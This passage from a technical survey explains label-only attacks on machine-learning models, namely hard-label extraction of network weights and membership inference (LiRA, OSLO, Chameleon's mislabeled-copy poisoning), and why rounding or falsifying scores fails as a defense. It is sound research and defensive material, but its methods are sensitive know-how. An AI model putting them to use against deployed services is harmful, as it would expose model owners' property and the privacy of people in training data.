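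The objection shows that the attack is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time on every network, because some neurons may switch too rarely. Its practical importance depends on how quickly switches become rare as trained networks get deeper, and on whether the attacker needs the exact weights or only a copy that almost always agrees with the original. Attacks on networks with four or six hidden layers cannot show how rare switches become in deeper ones.

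*Normal Alignment* (2026) does not settle the question either. It claims to recover all signs exactly in polynomial time, with more accurate votes than the walking method, but better votes help only for neurons whose bends the attacker has already found.

### Faster grouping and complete attacks

A polynomial-time attack can still take too long to be practical. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) timed the original method of comparing bends on the 935,370-weight network. At 2.3 seconds per comparison, grouping 100,000 bends for the first layer would have taken about 94 years on their machine. Their replacement calculates an approximate weight vector from each bend. Bends from the same neuron give nearly parallel vectors, which the attacker can detect with simple multiplication and addition. This cut the work on the first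 layer to 6.4 hours, with a largest error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. However, they still used the network's weights to find the bends.

Chen, Tang and colleagues used only labels throughout their attack on a smaller network for handwritten digits, which had four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the first two layers and 26 of the 64 neurons in the third, up to sign. They also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Many neurons in a convolutional layer share one set of weights, so the attacker can combine bends from different neurons.

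*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) recovers the signs without walking along the boundary or making further queries. Such a walk is difficult without access to the weights, because small errors in the measured directions can look like bends. When a neuron is on, its weights become part of the boundary's direction, so that direction tends to line up more closely with them. In the example, the cosine of the angle between (2, 1, 1) and the boundary's direction is 0.29 with the neuron off and 0.90 with it on. At the other bend, the cosines are 0 and 0.87. The attacker corrects for distortions that the earlier layers introduce, then compares the two sides across many bends.

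With 50 bends per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five of a trained network with 128 neurons per layer, and a further check corrected the other four. The walking method got 337 right from the same bends. Ito and colleagues gave both methods error-free data for this comparison.

Then they ran the whole attack, using only labels, on four trained networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer, two for classifying handwritten digits and two for pictures of clothing. Besides the signs, they had to deal with false candidates, which arise when several bends fit together even though they belong to a neuron in a later layer. To rule these out, the attacker predicts where else the supposed neuron should bend the boundary and checks whether it does. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were off at least 99% of the time. It encountered no always-on neurons.

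| Attack with labels only | Network | Recovered | Queries | Computing time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 64 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 64 | Layer 1, up to sign | 21 million | 3 minutes | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Same | Layer 2, up to sign | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Same | 26 neurons of layer 3, up to sign | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
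| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 16 | All but rarely active neurons | 5.3 billion | 2–4 minutes after collecting bends | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 16 | All but rarely active neurons | 106 billion | 47–66 minutes after collecting bends, plus signs | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |

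The error for LeNet-5 and the digit network is the largest error in any single weight. For the last two rows, it is the largest distance between a recovered neuron's weights and its true weights, after scaling both to length one.

On 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, the copies of the four-layer networks gave the same label as the originals 98.5% and 100% of the time, and the copies of the six-layer networks did so 99.9% and 99.7% of the time. These figures do not measure agreement on real pictures. Like the linear copies that Lowd and Meek's method produces, these copies cannot reproduce the original scores.

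Ito and colleagues mention another attack that uses only labels throughout, which Carlini and colleagues added to an updated version of their paper. It targets an untrained network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The network's weights are orthogonal, and its constants are set so that each neuron is on for about half of the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

### The distance to deployed networks

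The complete attacks on trained networks recovered about 14,000 weights, while the image classifier trained on Instagram photographs in the previous section has 193 million. Collecting one bend took about 265,000 queries, mostly to measure the boundary's direction for each of the 784 inputs. The attack collected 20,000 bends from a network with four hidden layers and 400,000 from one with six. At Google's 2016 minimum price, those attacks would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million. An attacker could train an equally good digit classifier on public data for almost nothing.

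The attacks also assume conditions that few services offer. The attacker must know the number of layers and neurons, although *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) sets out to remove this requirement. The attacker must also be able to submit any numbers as inputs, including ones no real picture would contain, and the model must calculate with high precision. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 levels for each color value, so a binary search along one value ends after eight steps, long before it is precise enough to measure the boundary's direction.

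Most of the work covers fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives the output of the whole previous layer. This design is poorly suited to photographs. The network with 935,370 weights classified 52% of test images correctly, close to what such networks usually achieve, while Carlini and colleagues cite 99.5% for a Vision Transformer on the same task. Transformers, which are also used in current language models, multiply together values computed from the input, so they are not piecewise linear and their decision boundaries have no flat pieces for an attack to follow. The known exact attack on commercial language models recovers only the last layer, which is linear.

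## Can labels alone show whether a record was in the training data?

An attacker who cannot recover a model's weights may still be able to find out whose data the model was trained on. Label-only attacks guess whether a record was in the training data about as well, on average, as the early attacks that used scores. They are much less reliable when the attacker needs to be nearly certain about a particular record, though a 2024 attack has narrowed the difference.

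### Why training records stand out

Training runs through the same records many times, and each pass adjusts the weights to raise the scores of the correct classes. This raises a new record's score for its correct class only as far as the record resembles the training records. For example, a photograph of a dog behind a fence might look a little like a wolf in a zoo. A model trained on this photograph might score it 0.98 for "dog", while a model trained without it might give 0.73. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a record was in the training data.

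The difference is largest in models that overfit, meaning they do much better on their training records than on new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two standard sets of small color photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The networks classified every training image correctly, but only 90% of new images from CIFAR-10 and 60% from CIFAR-100.

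### Attacks that use scores

The attacker needs to know what scores look like for training records and for other records, but the target's training data is secret. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues solved this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) with shadow models, which are surrogates trained on data the attacker chose.

1. The attacker gathers records similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different samples of them, if possible with the same algorithm or cloud service as the target.
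2. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from its training sample and with records left out of it, and marks each score vector "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a small classifier for each class to tell the "in" vectors from the "out" vectors.
4. The attacker queries the target with the record of interest and runs that classifier on the answer.

Shokri and colleagues tested a membership inference attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Half of the tested records were in the training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. For Google's model, 94% of the records that the attack flagged as members in the median class were in the training data, compared with 74% for Amazon's model with default settings. An attacker without similar records can make some by changing random records and keeping the changes that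 raise the target's score for a class. This still gave 90% accuracy against Google's models, but the attacker needs scores even to prepare the attack.

Much simpler methods do almost as well as Shokri and colleagues' attack. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) came close to that attack's accuracy by flagging a record as a member if its loss was below a fixed threshold. *ML-Leaks* (2018) got very similar results to Shokri and colleagues with a single shadow model.

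A fixed threshold treats all records alike, although some are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues therefore built the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which asks how unusual a score is for that particular record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it, and converts each model's score p for the correct class into

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

These values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the rest. The attacker then calculates φ from the target's score and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve:

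Λ = f_in(φ) / f_out(φ)

Suppose the target gives two dog photographs the same score, 0.97, which corresponds to a φ of 3.48. All the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Photograph | Mean φ in models trained with it | Mean φ in models trained without it | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog behind a fence | 4 (score 0.982) | 1 (score 0.731) | 18.7 |
| Dog on a lawn | 6 (score 0.998) | 5 (score 0.993) | 0.13 |

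The score of 0.97 is strong evidence that the fence photograph was in the training data, but it is evidence that the lawn photograph was not, because any model would classify the lawn photograph easily. A loss threshold cannot separate the two photographs because their losses are equal.

LiRA uses only the score of the correct class, so a top-1 score is enough whenever the model's prediction is correct. Most of the computation goes into training shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 of them for the CIFAR datasets at six minutes each, or about 26 hours if trained one after another, but the same models can be used for every record. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it trains only models without the record, which the attacker can do in advance. It found at most 20% fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a single shadow model, however, LiRA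 does poorly, and *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* presents a score-based attack that clearly outperforms it under that restriction.

### The gap attack

With labels only, the simplest method is to call a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones:

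accuracy = 1/2 + (train accuracy − test accuracy)/2

If a model classifies 100% of its training records and 60% of new records correctly, the attack is right about every member and about the 40% of non-members that the model misclassifies. Its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members is therefore 70%. The attack needs one query per record and no shadow models.

The gap attack is useless against a model that does equally well on training records and new ones. It also cannot distinguish members from non-members that the model classifies correctly, so in the example it wrongly flags 60% of all non-members. To do better, an attacker has to query the model with altered versions of the record.

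### Three ways to test a label's stability

Choquette-Choo and colleagues assumed that the label a model gives a record is harder to change if the record was in the training data. They based three attacks on this assumption and tuned them all on a shadow model.

The augmentation attack queries slightly rotated or shifted copies of an image and records which ones the model gets wrong. Rotation takes three queries: the original and one copy turned in each direction. Shifting by d pixels takes 4d + 1 queries. On a CIFAR-10 model, rotations of one to eight degrees and shifts of one or two pixels worked. Smaller changes rarely altered any label, and larger ones caused errors on both members and non-members. At its best, the attack beat the gap attack by three to four percentage points.

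The boundary-distance attack uses HopSkipJump, the label-only evasion attack from an earlier section, to estimate a record's margin, which replaces the unavailable confidence score. It flags the record as a member if the margin exceeds a threshold. Records that the model misclassifies get a margin of zero, so the attack also uses the gap attack's information, which is whether the model classifies the record correctly.

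The noise attack uses the survival count described earlier instead of the margin, and flags the record if its label survives often enough.

The augmentation attack works better when the model's owner also trained on altered copies, a common way to reduce overfitting. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images, with and without shifted copies. With shifts of up to five pixels, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the score-based and boundary-distance attacks both became weaker. But the augmentation attack became stronger than the score-based attack had been on the model trained without shifts. The model had learned the shifted copies too, so its labels on them distinguished members from non-members.

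### Li and Zhang's parallel attacks

In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang (2020) independently developed a boundary-distance attack. They also developed a transfer attack, in which the attacker has the target label images similar to its training data, trains a shadow model on those images and labels, and applies a loss threshold to the shadow model's scores. The shadow model never saw the target's training records, but the attack worked because the shadow model also tended to have lower loss on them than on other records. The attacker never has to send the record of interest to the target, so the provider sees no suspicious series of queries about it.

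Li and Zhang measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the transfer attack scored 0.94 and the gap attack 0.815. On the same model, HopSkipJump had to alter members by an average of 1.08 to change their labels, and non-members by only 0.11. The HopSkipJump attack improved little after 2,500 queries per image, but as few as 131 gave an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. With so few queries, it still greatly overestimates the alteration needed, though its estimates are larger for members than for non-members.

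The boundary attack also needs a threshold, and an attacker without similar data cannot tune one on a shadow model. Li and Zhang instead generated 100 images of random pixels, which are certain not to be training images, and measured how much each had to be altered before the model changed its label. A wide range of thresholds based on these measurements worked well.

### Results on undefended models

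Choquette-Choo and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the tested records are members.

| Training data | Gap attack | All scores | One label-only method | Combined label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% (distance) | 89.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% (distance) | 58.7% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% (noise) | not tested |
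| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% (noise) | not tested |
| Visited locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% (noise) | not tested |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% (noise) | not tested |

The combined attack measures the boundary distance for the original image and for shifted copies of it. It outperformed the attack that used all scores, but it used about 12,500 queries, while the score-based attack used only the model's answer to the record itself. By the nesting principle, an attacker who sent the same queries and saw scores could do at least as well. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not run that comparison.

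On CIFAR-10, the boundary-distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack. The noise attack is the better choice below 300 queries, and even with fewer than 100 an attacker could beat the gap attack by four points. At an assumed price of ten cents per thousand queries, the boundary-distance attack would cost $0.25 per record, or $250 for 1,000 records. An attacker who sees scores could test the same 1,000 records with one query each, for ten cents in total.

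These results come from models that overfit heavily. The gap attack's 83.5% on CIFAR-100 implies that the model was about 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Most of the attacks' success on that model therefore comes from this difference in accuracy, and using the distance to the boundary adds only 4.5 points. All the attacks became weaker as Choquette-Choo and colleagues increased the number of training images. They say they aimed to show that labels are enough where score-based attacks already succeed, and they left larger training sets to future work.

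### Why average accuracy misleads

Balanced accuracy weights false accusations and missed members equally and averages over all records. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and the second is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first does real harm.

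One proposal is to measure an attack by its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The attacker makes the test strict enough that it wrongly flags only, say, 0.1% of records outside the training data, and the measure is the share of training records it correctly flags. At that setting, random guessing would flag 0.1% of the training records.

Suppose an attacker tests 11,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in a hospital's training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members. Since their boundary-distance attack had a balanced accuracy of 88%, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of non-members. At those rates, the attacker would flag nearly all 1,000 members but also about 2,400 other people, so only about 29% of the accusations would be right. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates,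 the attacker would flag 276 members and ten other people, so about 97% of the accusations would be right. Yet LiRA's balanced accuracy in that test was 82.6%, lower than the boundary-distance attack's 88%, although the two tests used different models.

The loss threshold fails this test. On a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy on new images, its balanced accuracy was 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. None of the 1% with the highest loss were. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same point about attacks that do not adjust for how hard each record is to predict. They recognize non-members well but confuse hard-to-predict members with easy-to-predict non-members.

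The score-based attacks that the label-only attacks matched were also weak by this measure. When Carlini and colleagues re-tested the method of Shokri and colleagues at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, while LiRA identified 8.4% and 27.6%. So in 2020 and 2021, label-only attacks had matched attacks that could rarely identify a member with confidence. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could identify members with confidence.

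### Label-only attacks under the stricter measure

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested the boundary-distance attack on networks trained on half of a dataset. They computed the distances from the network's weights, which should work at least as well as estimating them from labels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 1.3% of members on CIFAR-10, barely more than guessing, and 3.6% on CIFAR-100. They reported 16.2% for LiRA on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the boundary-distance attack found fewer members than guessing would.

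The attack uses one threshold for every record, so it has the same weakness as the loss threshold. The dog on the lawn is far from the boundary whether or not the model was trained on it. If the attacker raises the threshold to avoid flagging such images, the attack also misses members like the dog behind the fence. However, when Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked only outliers, records with few similar ones in the data, the attacks became more precise and boundary distance still worked as well as the full score vector. But they measured precision on this selected group, not the share of all members that an attacker can find with few false accusations.

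Chaudhari and colleagues got much better results by assuming that the attacker can tamper with the training data. Before training, the attacker adds copies of the dog photograph labeled "wolf". A model trained without the original photograph then tends to label it "wolf", while a model that also had the original, labeled "dog", still tends to label it "dog", so the label reveals membership. Too many copies make both models answer "wolf", so the attacker uses shadow models to find the right number for each image, which averaged 1.4 on CIFAR-10. With 64 queries on slightly altered versions of each image, the attack found 22.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker might slip such copies into training data collected from the web or from users, but cannot use this method on a model that has already been trained. Tampering helps attackers with scores even more, and LiRA found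 91.4% of members on CIFAR-10 with eight mislabeled copies per image.

### OSLO

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) leaves the training data untouched and instead gives each record its own threshold. The attacker trains surrogate models on similar data that does not overlap with the target's training data. Using gradients from some of these surrogates (the source models), the attacker turns the image into an adversarial example. The attacker increases the alteration until the other surrogates (the validation models) give the correct class a score below a chosen level, then sends the altered image to the target in a single query. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker concludes that the image was in the training data.

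A small alteration to the photograph of the dog behind the fence is enough to change the label given by models that never trained on it. If the target's label stays the same after that alteration, the target probably trained on the photograph. The dog on the lawn gets a larger alteration, so it is no longer mistaken for a member just because it is easy to classify. To misidentify fewer records as members, the attacker lowers the level that the validation score must fall to, which makes every alteration larger. Like the version of LiRA that needs less computation, OSLO compares the target with models trained without the record, but it needs only the target's label.

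| Attack | Output needed | Reported by | CIFAR-10, 1% false positives | CIFAR-100, 1% false positives | CIFAR-100, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Score of the correct class | Chaudhari and colleagues | 16.2% | not given | not given |
| LiRA | Score of the correct class | Carlini and colleagues | not given | not given | 27.6% |
| Boundary distance | Label | Chaudhari and colleagues | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.02% |
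| Best earlier label-only attack | Label | Peng and colleagues | not given | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| OSLO | Label | Peng and colleagues | 9–10% | 18.9% | 6.7% |
| Chameleon | Label, plus altered training data | Chaudhari and colleagues | 22.8% | 52.5% | 29.6% |

Each entry is the share of members that the attack found. For OSLO's CIFAR-10 figures, the attacker trained the surrogate models with a different optimization algorithm from the target's.

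Peng and colleagues also ran the attack without the validation models, using the same limit on alteration for every image. With a limit of 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the attack found 2.3% of members and wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-members, so most of OSLO's advantage comes from adjusting the alteration to each image. Sending several versions of the image instead of one did not significantly improve the results.

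Peng and colleagues tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members per dataset, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single error, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.56%. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) proposes testing such results by calculating how likely an attacker drawing records at random would be to find as many members before making the same number of errors. At the 0.1% rate, OSLO found 67 members (6.7%). The chance of drawing that many at random before the first non-member is less than one in 10²⁰. The best earlier label-only attack found about three, which would happen by luck about one time in eight.

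OSLO therefore finds some members reliably from a single label, but Peng and colleagues compared it only with other label-only attacks. Compared with LiRA's results in other experiments, OSLO finds roughly 60% as many members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a quarter as many on CIFAR-100 at 0.1%. Both comparisons are rough because the networks and training procedures differed. OSLO's single query makes it harder to detect, but preparing the attack still takes considerable work because it requires data similar to the target's and several surrogate models.

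### Work since 2025

Score-based attacks have continued to improve, which raises the standard for label-only attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) adds a procedure that keeps the expected rate of false discoveries below a level the attacker sets. Combined with LiRA, it found more members at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates. It also found that LiRA's success depends strongly on the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. A model's owner can calculate this ratio without running an attack. The ratio can reveal a risk that accuracy does not, because a model can label new and training records equally well and still be more confident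 about the training records.

Label-only attacks have spread to other kinds of model. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents what it calls the first such attack on models that classify whole graphs (networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule). Other attacks target language models that return only text. These models have no fixed set of labels, so the attacker has to compare the wording of their answers.

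## Why did rounding, truncating and withholding scores fail as defenses?

Rounding and truncating failed because a rounded score or a short list of scores usually still contains most of the information an attack needs. If a provider withholds or falsifies the scores completely, the service still returns labels, so label-only attacks are unaffected.

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart suggested rounding scores to stop the face reconstruction mentioned earlier, which uses a recognition model's scores to work toward a typical picture of one person. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues tested rounded scores and labels alone as defenses against model extraction. Shokri and colleagues found that their membership inference attack still worked against top-k lists, rounded scores and softened scores. From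 2018, researchers proposed defenses that falsify the scores but keep the label. The best known, MemGuard, appeared to make membership inference no better than guessing until label-only attacks defeated it.

### Why rounding hides small steps but not large ones

An attacker without the model's weights estimates a slope by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores. In the earlier example, lowering and raising one pixel value by 0.001 gave "fox" scores of 0.0388 and 0.0392, a slope of 0.2. If the service rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.04 both times. The slope then appears to be zero, and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower the pixel value.

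A larger step makes the slope visible again. If the attacker moves the pixel value by 0.05 in each direction and the slope stays constant, the scores are 0.0290 and 0.0490, which the service rounds to 0.03 and 0.05. The difference of 0.02 over a distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.2. Rounding caused no error here by luck. In general, rounding to multiples of r can shift the difference by up to r, so with a step of h in each direction the slope can be off by up to

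r / 2h

For r = 0.01, this error is 5 with a step of 0.001 and 0.1 with a step of 0.05. But large steps add another error, because a neural network's slope changes along the step, so the attacker has to choose a step size that balances the two. Changing many pixel values at once, as the NES attack does, also helps, because it usually changes the score more than changing one value does.

An attacker can recover the digits that rounding removed by adding random noise to copies of the input and averaging the answers. Suppose the noise spreads the "fox" score evenly from 0.0340 to 0.0440. The 10% of copies that score below 0.035 are rounded to 0.03 and the rest to 0.04, so the answers average 0.0390, the true score. If the attacker then raises the pixel value by 0.001, only 8% are rounded to 0.03, and the average rises to 0.0392. Distinguishing 10% from 8% with reasonable confidence takes about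 1,600 copies before the change and 1,600 after, whereas exact scores would take two queries. If the attacker instead compares the pixel raised by 0.02 with the pixel lowered by 0.02, about three copies of each are enough.

A label is a score rounded as coarsely as possible. The survival count described earlier recovers the model's confidence from labels in the same way, by averaging over noisy copies of the input.

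Attackers had already used these tricks on other systems. In the late 1990s, Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described an attack on watermark detectors that report only whether an image contains a hidden mark. The attacker degrades a marked image until the detector barely recognizes the mark, then changes individual pixels and notes which changes flip the answer. This reveals enough about the mark to subtract it from the image.

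In 2004, Andy Adler showed that coarse scores did not protect biometric systems that compare a face with a stored record and return a match score. Attackers could reconstruct the stored face by making random changes to an image and keeping those that raised the score, so an industry specification recommended returning only coarse scores. Adler degraded one part of the image until the underlying score was just below the next coarse value, so that a small improvement elsewhere raised the reported score. Label-only attacks on classifiers similarly work near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the label.

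### Rounding against extraction

Equation-solving needs only moderately precise scores. The lender's model has weights of 3 for savings and −2 for debt, and a constant of 1. If the service rounded scores to two decimals, it would return 0.73, 0.98 and 0.27 for the three made-up applicants. Solving the equations would then give weights of 2.897 and −1.989 and a constant of 0.995. This copy would score an applicant with savings of 1 and debt of 1 at 0.870, compared with 0.881 from the original model.

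Most of that error comes from the score of 0.98. A small rounding error Δh in the score h becomes an error in w·x + b of about

Δh / (h(1 − h))

A rounding error of 0.002 in a score of 0.982 becomes an error of about 0.11 in the log-odds, but the same rounding error in a score of 0.5 becomes only 0.008. The attacker can therefore reduce the error by choosing applicants about whom the model is undecided. Querying more applicants than the minimum also helps, because some of the rounding errors cancel out.

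When Tramèr and colleagues attacked BigML, it already rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. The researchers repeated their attack on softmax models with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the best label-only attack.

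Rounding did protect some decision trees. The attack on trees uses the score to identify which leaf an input reached, so it fails when rounding gives different leaves the same score. The tree for detecting spam had 219 leaves and two labels. Two decimals allow at most 202 combinations of label and score, so some leaves must look identical. Taking larger steps or adding noise does little to help the attacker here, because the score is constant within a leaf. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, but the attacks on the tax tree and on a tree that rates the importance of emails were unaffected until scores were rounded to two decimals. For trees that predict a number, such as a price, rounding the confidence had no effect, because the predicted number itself identifies the leaf.

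Attacks that train a surrogate network are even less sensitive to rounding. Yuan and colleagues tested their data-free attack, which makes its own query images, on four kinds of image. They rounded the scores to two decimals in one test and returned only the top score in another:

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy from full scores | Copy from two decimals | Copy from the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
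| House numbers | 95.94% | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| Animals and vehicles | 91.93% | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.10% | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Japanese characters | 95.67% | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding scores to two decimals made the attacker's copies less than one percentage point worse on three tasks and the copy of the digit classifier almost five points better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty from rounding sometimes helps training slightly. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the improvement, and in that case the small losses on the other tasks are weak evidence of how rounding affects the attack.

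Scores for the digits and the Japanese characters were also rounded to one decimal and to none. With no decimals, the service returns 1 for a class that has more than half the probability and 0 for the others, which is little more than a label. The copies became less accurate but still classified over 80% of test images correctly. This attack uses about 120 million queries for the simpler tasks, at an estimated cost of $30,000, so rounding might hinder an attacker with a small budget more.

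### Short lists and bare labels

When a service returns only the top k scores, the attacker can estimate the rest. Yuan and colleagues split the missing probability evenly among the hidden classes. If a six-class model returns 0.5 and 0.3 for its top two classes, each of the other four gets 0.05. The true values might be 0.15, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, but the estimates add up to the right total and no hidden class gets a large score by mistake.

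As the table shows, returning only the top score lowered the accuracy of the copies by 11 points on animals and vehicles and by four on house numbers. On the other two tasks, the copies were slightly more accurate than those made with full scores. Yuan and colleagues consider the defense effective only on animals and vehicles and object that it also deprives ordinary users of most of the information.

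In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested the extreme case, in which the service returns only the label. They used Knockoff Nets, an attack that trains a copy of the target on its answers to unrelated images, with 50,000 queries per target. Returning only labels reduced the copy's accuracy by only 0.2% on animals and vehicles, but by 23.4% on 200 bird species, the largest loss among their datasets. Labels are a poorer substitute for scores when a task has many similar classes. The researchers concluded that rounding, truncation and similar defenses are largely ineffective, because an attacker facing any of them can do at least as well as with labels alone.

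Hiding the scores also takes information away from honest users. Researchers often measure the change to a score vector by ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the scores and is at most 2. Replacing the dog photograph's scores of 0.6421, 0.3189 and 0.0390 with 1, 0 and 0 gives a distance of 0.72. On the bird classifier, Orekondy and colleagues measured an average distance of about 1.

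### Falsified scores

If users need scores, a provider can return false ones. The mildest version is softening, which divides the logits by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 5, the dog photograph's scores become 0.41 for dog, 0.36 for wolf and 0.23 for fox. The model appears much less confident, but an attacker who knows T can undo the change. Dividing the unrounded dog score by the unrounded wolf score and taking the logarithm gives 0.14, and multiplying by 5 gives 0.7, the original difference between the two logits. So softening loses no information unless the service also rounds the scores.

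Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, designed an alteration that attackers cannot simply undo. The service replaces each score y with

ŷ = α · (y − β · (S(γ · S⁻¹(y)) − 1/2))

Here S is the logistic function, S⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse, β and γ set the strength and shape of the distortion, and α rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the scores for dog, wolf and fox become about 0.53, 0.31 and 0.17. Dog is still first, but the score for fox has more than quadrupled. The formula also gives some different scores the same value. Before rescaling, true scores of 0.01 and 0.13 both become 0.22, so the attacker cannot tell which one the model produced.

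In tests on image and text classifiers, Lee and colleagues' defense lowered the agreement between copy and target by more than 20%. The attacker could still ignore the scores and train on the top class alone. The researchers acknowledged this and aimed only to force the attacker to use labels, which can be much slower. On handwritten digits, an attacker with an undefended model's scores reached 97% agreement with 300 images, while an attacker with only labels needed 19,200 to reach 96%. Lee and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to the defense, such as reversing the noise or building the same distortion into the surrogate, and found none that did better than using labels. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a later paper on model stealing, also notes that the defense fails against label-only attacks.

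*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) tries to stop membership inference by turning the score vector into an adversarial example. Many of these attacks use a classifier to judge the score vector, and classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

1. The provider trains its own membership classifier, which gives the probability that a score vector belongs to a training record.
2. For each query, the provider searches for the smallest change to the scores that brings this probability to 0.5 and leaves the same class on top.
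3. The provider applies the change with a probability that keeps the average ℓ1 distance within a chosen budget. If the change has a size of 0.8 and the budget is 0.4, the provider applies it to half of such queries.

Jia and colleagues aim for a probability of 0.5 because an attacker who knew about the defense could reverse the answers of a consistently wrong classifier. An attacker could also send the same record repeatedly. If the service returned the altered vector 80% of the time, the attacker could tell which vector was true by counting how often each of the two came back. MemGuard therefore computes its random choice from the record's rounded values, so the same record always gets the same answer.

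A budget of about 0.8 reduced every tested attack to random guessing on data about the places people had visited, and a budget of 0.7 did the same on images of tissue from cancer patients. The predicted label never changed.

### The label floor

Keeping every label unchanged, which Jia and colleagues presented as an advantage for users, also guarantees that label-only attacks keep working. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defense confidence masking, because it obscures the scores and leaves the labels as they were. In symbols, if h is the original model and h′ the defended one, then for every input x

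argmax h(x) = argmax h′(x)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an attacker uses only labels. The first query gets the same label from both models. The attacker chooses the second query on the basis of that label, so it is also the same for both models, and so is its answer. This continues to the last query, and the attacker reaches the same conclusion about either model. The attack is exactly as successful as before, with the same number of queries.

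Defenses that alter or withhold scores but leave the labels unchanged cannot reduce the success of the best label-only attack. They may still stop attacks that need scores, and may remove everything an attacker could gain from scores beyond the labels. How well label-only attacks work depends on the model and the attack, but they often work well for evasion. For example, a provider who falsifies scores to confuse Square Attack still faces efficient label-only attacks such as ADBA-md.

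The argument holds only if the labels stay the same for every input an attacker might send, including noisy copies and random pixels. The provider must also accept the same queries as before, so the argument does not cover a service that limits or blocks suspicious users.

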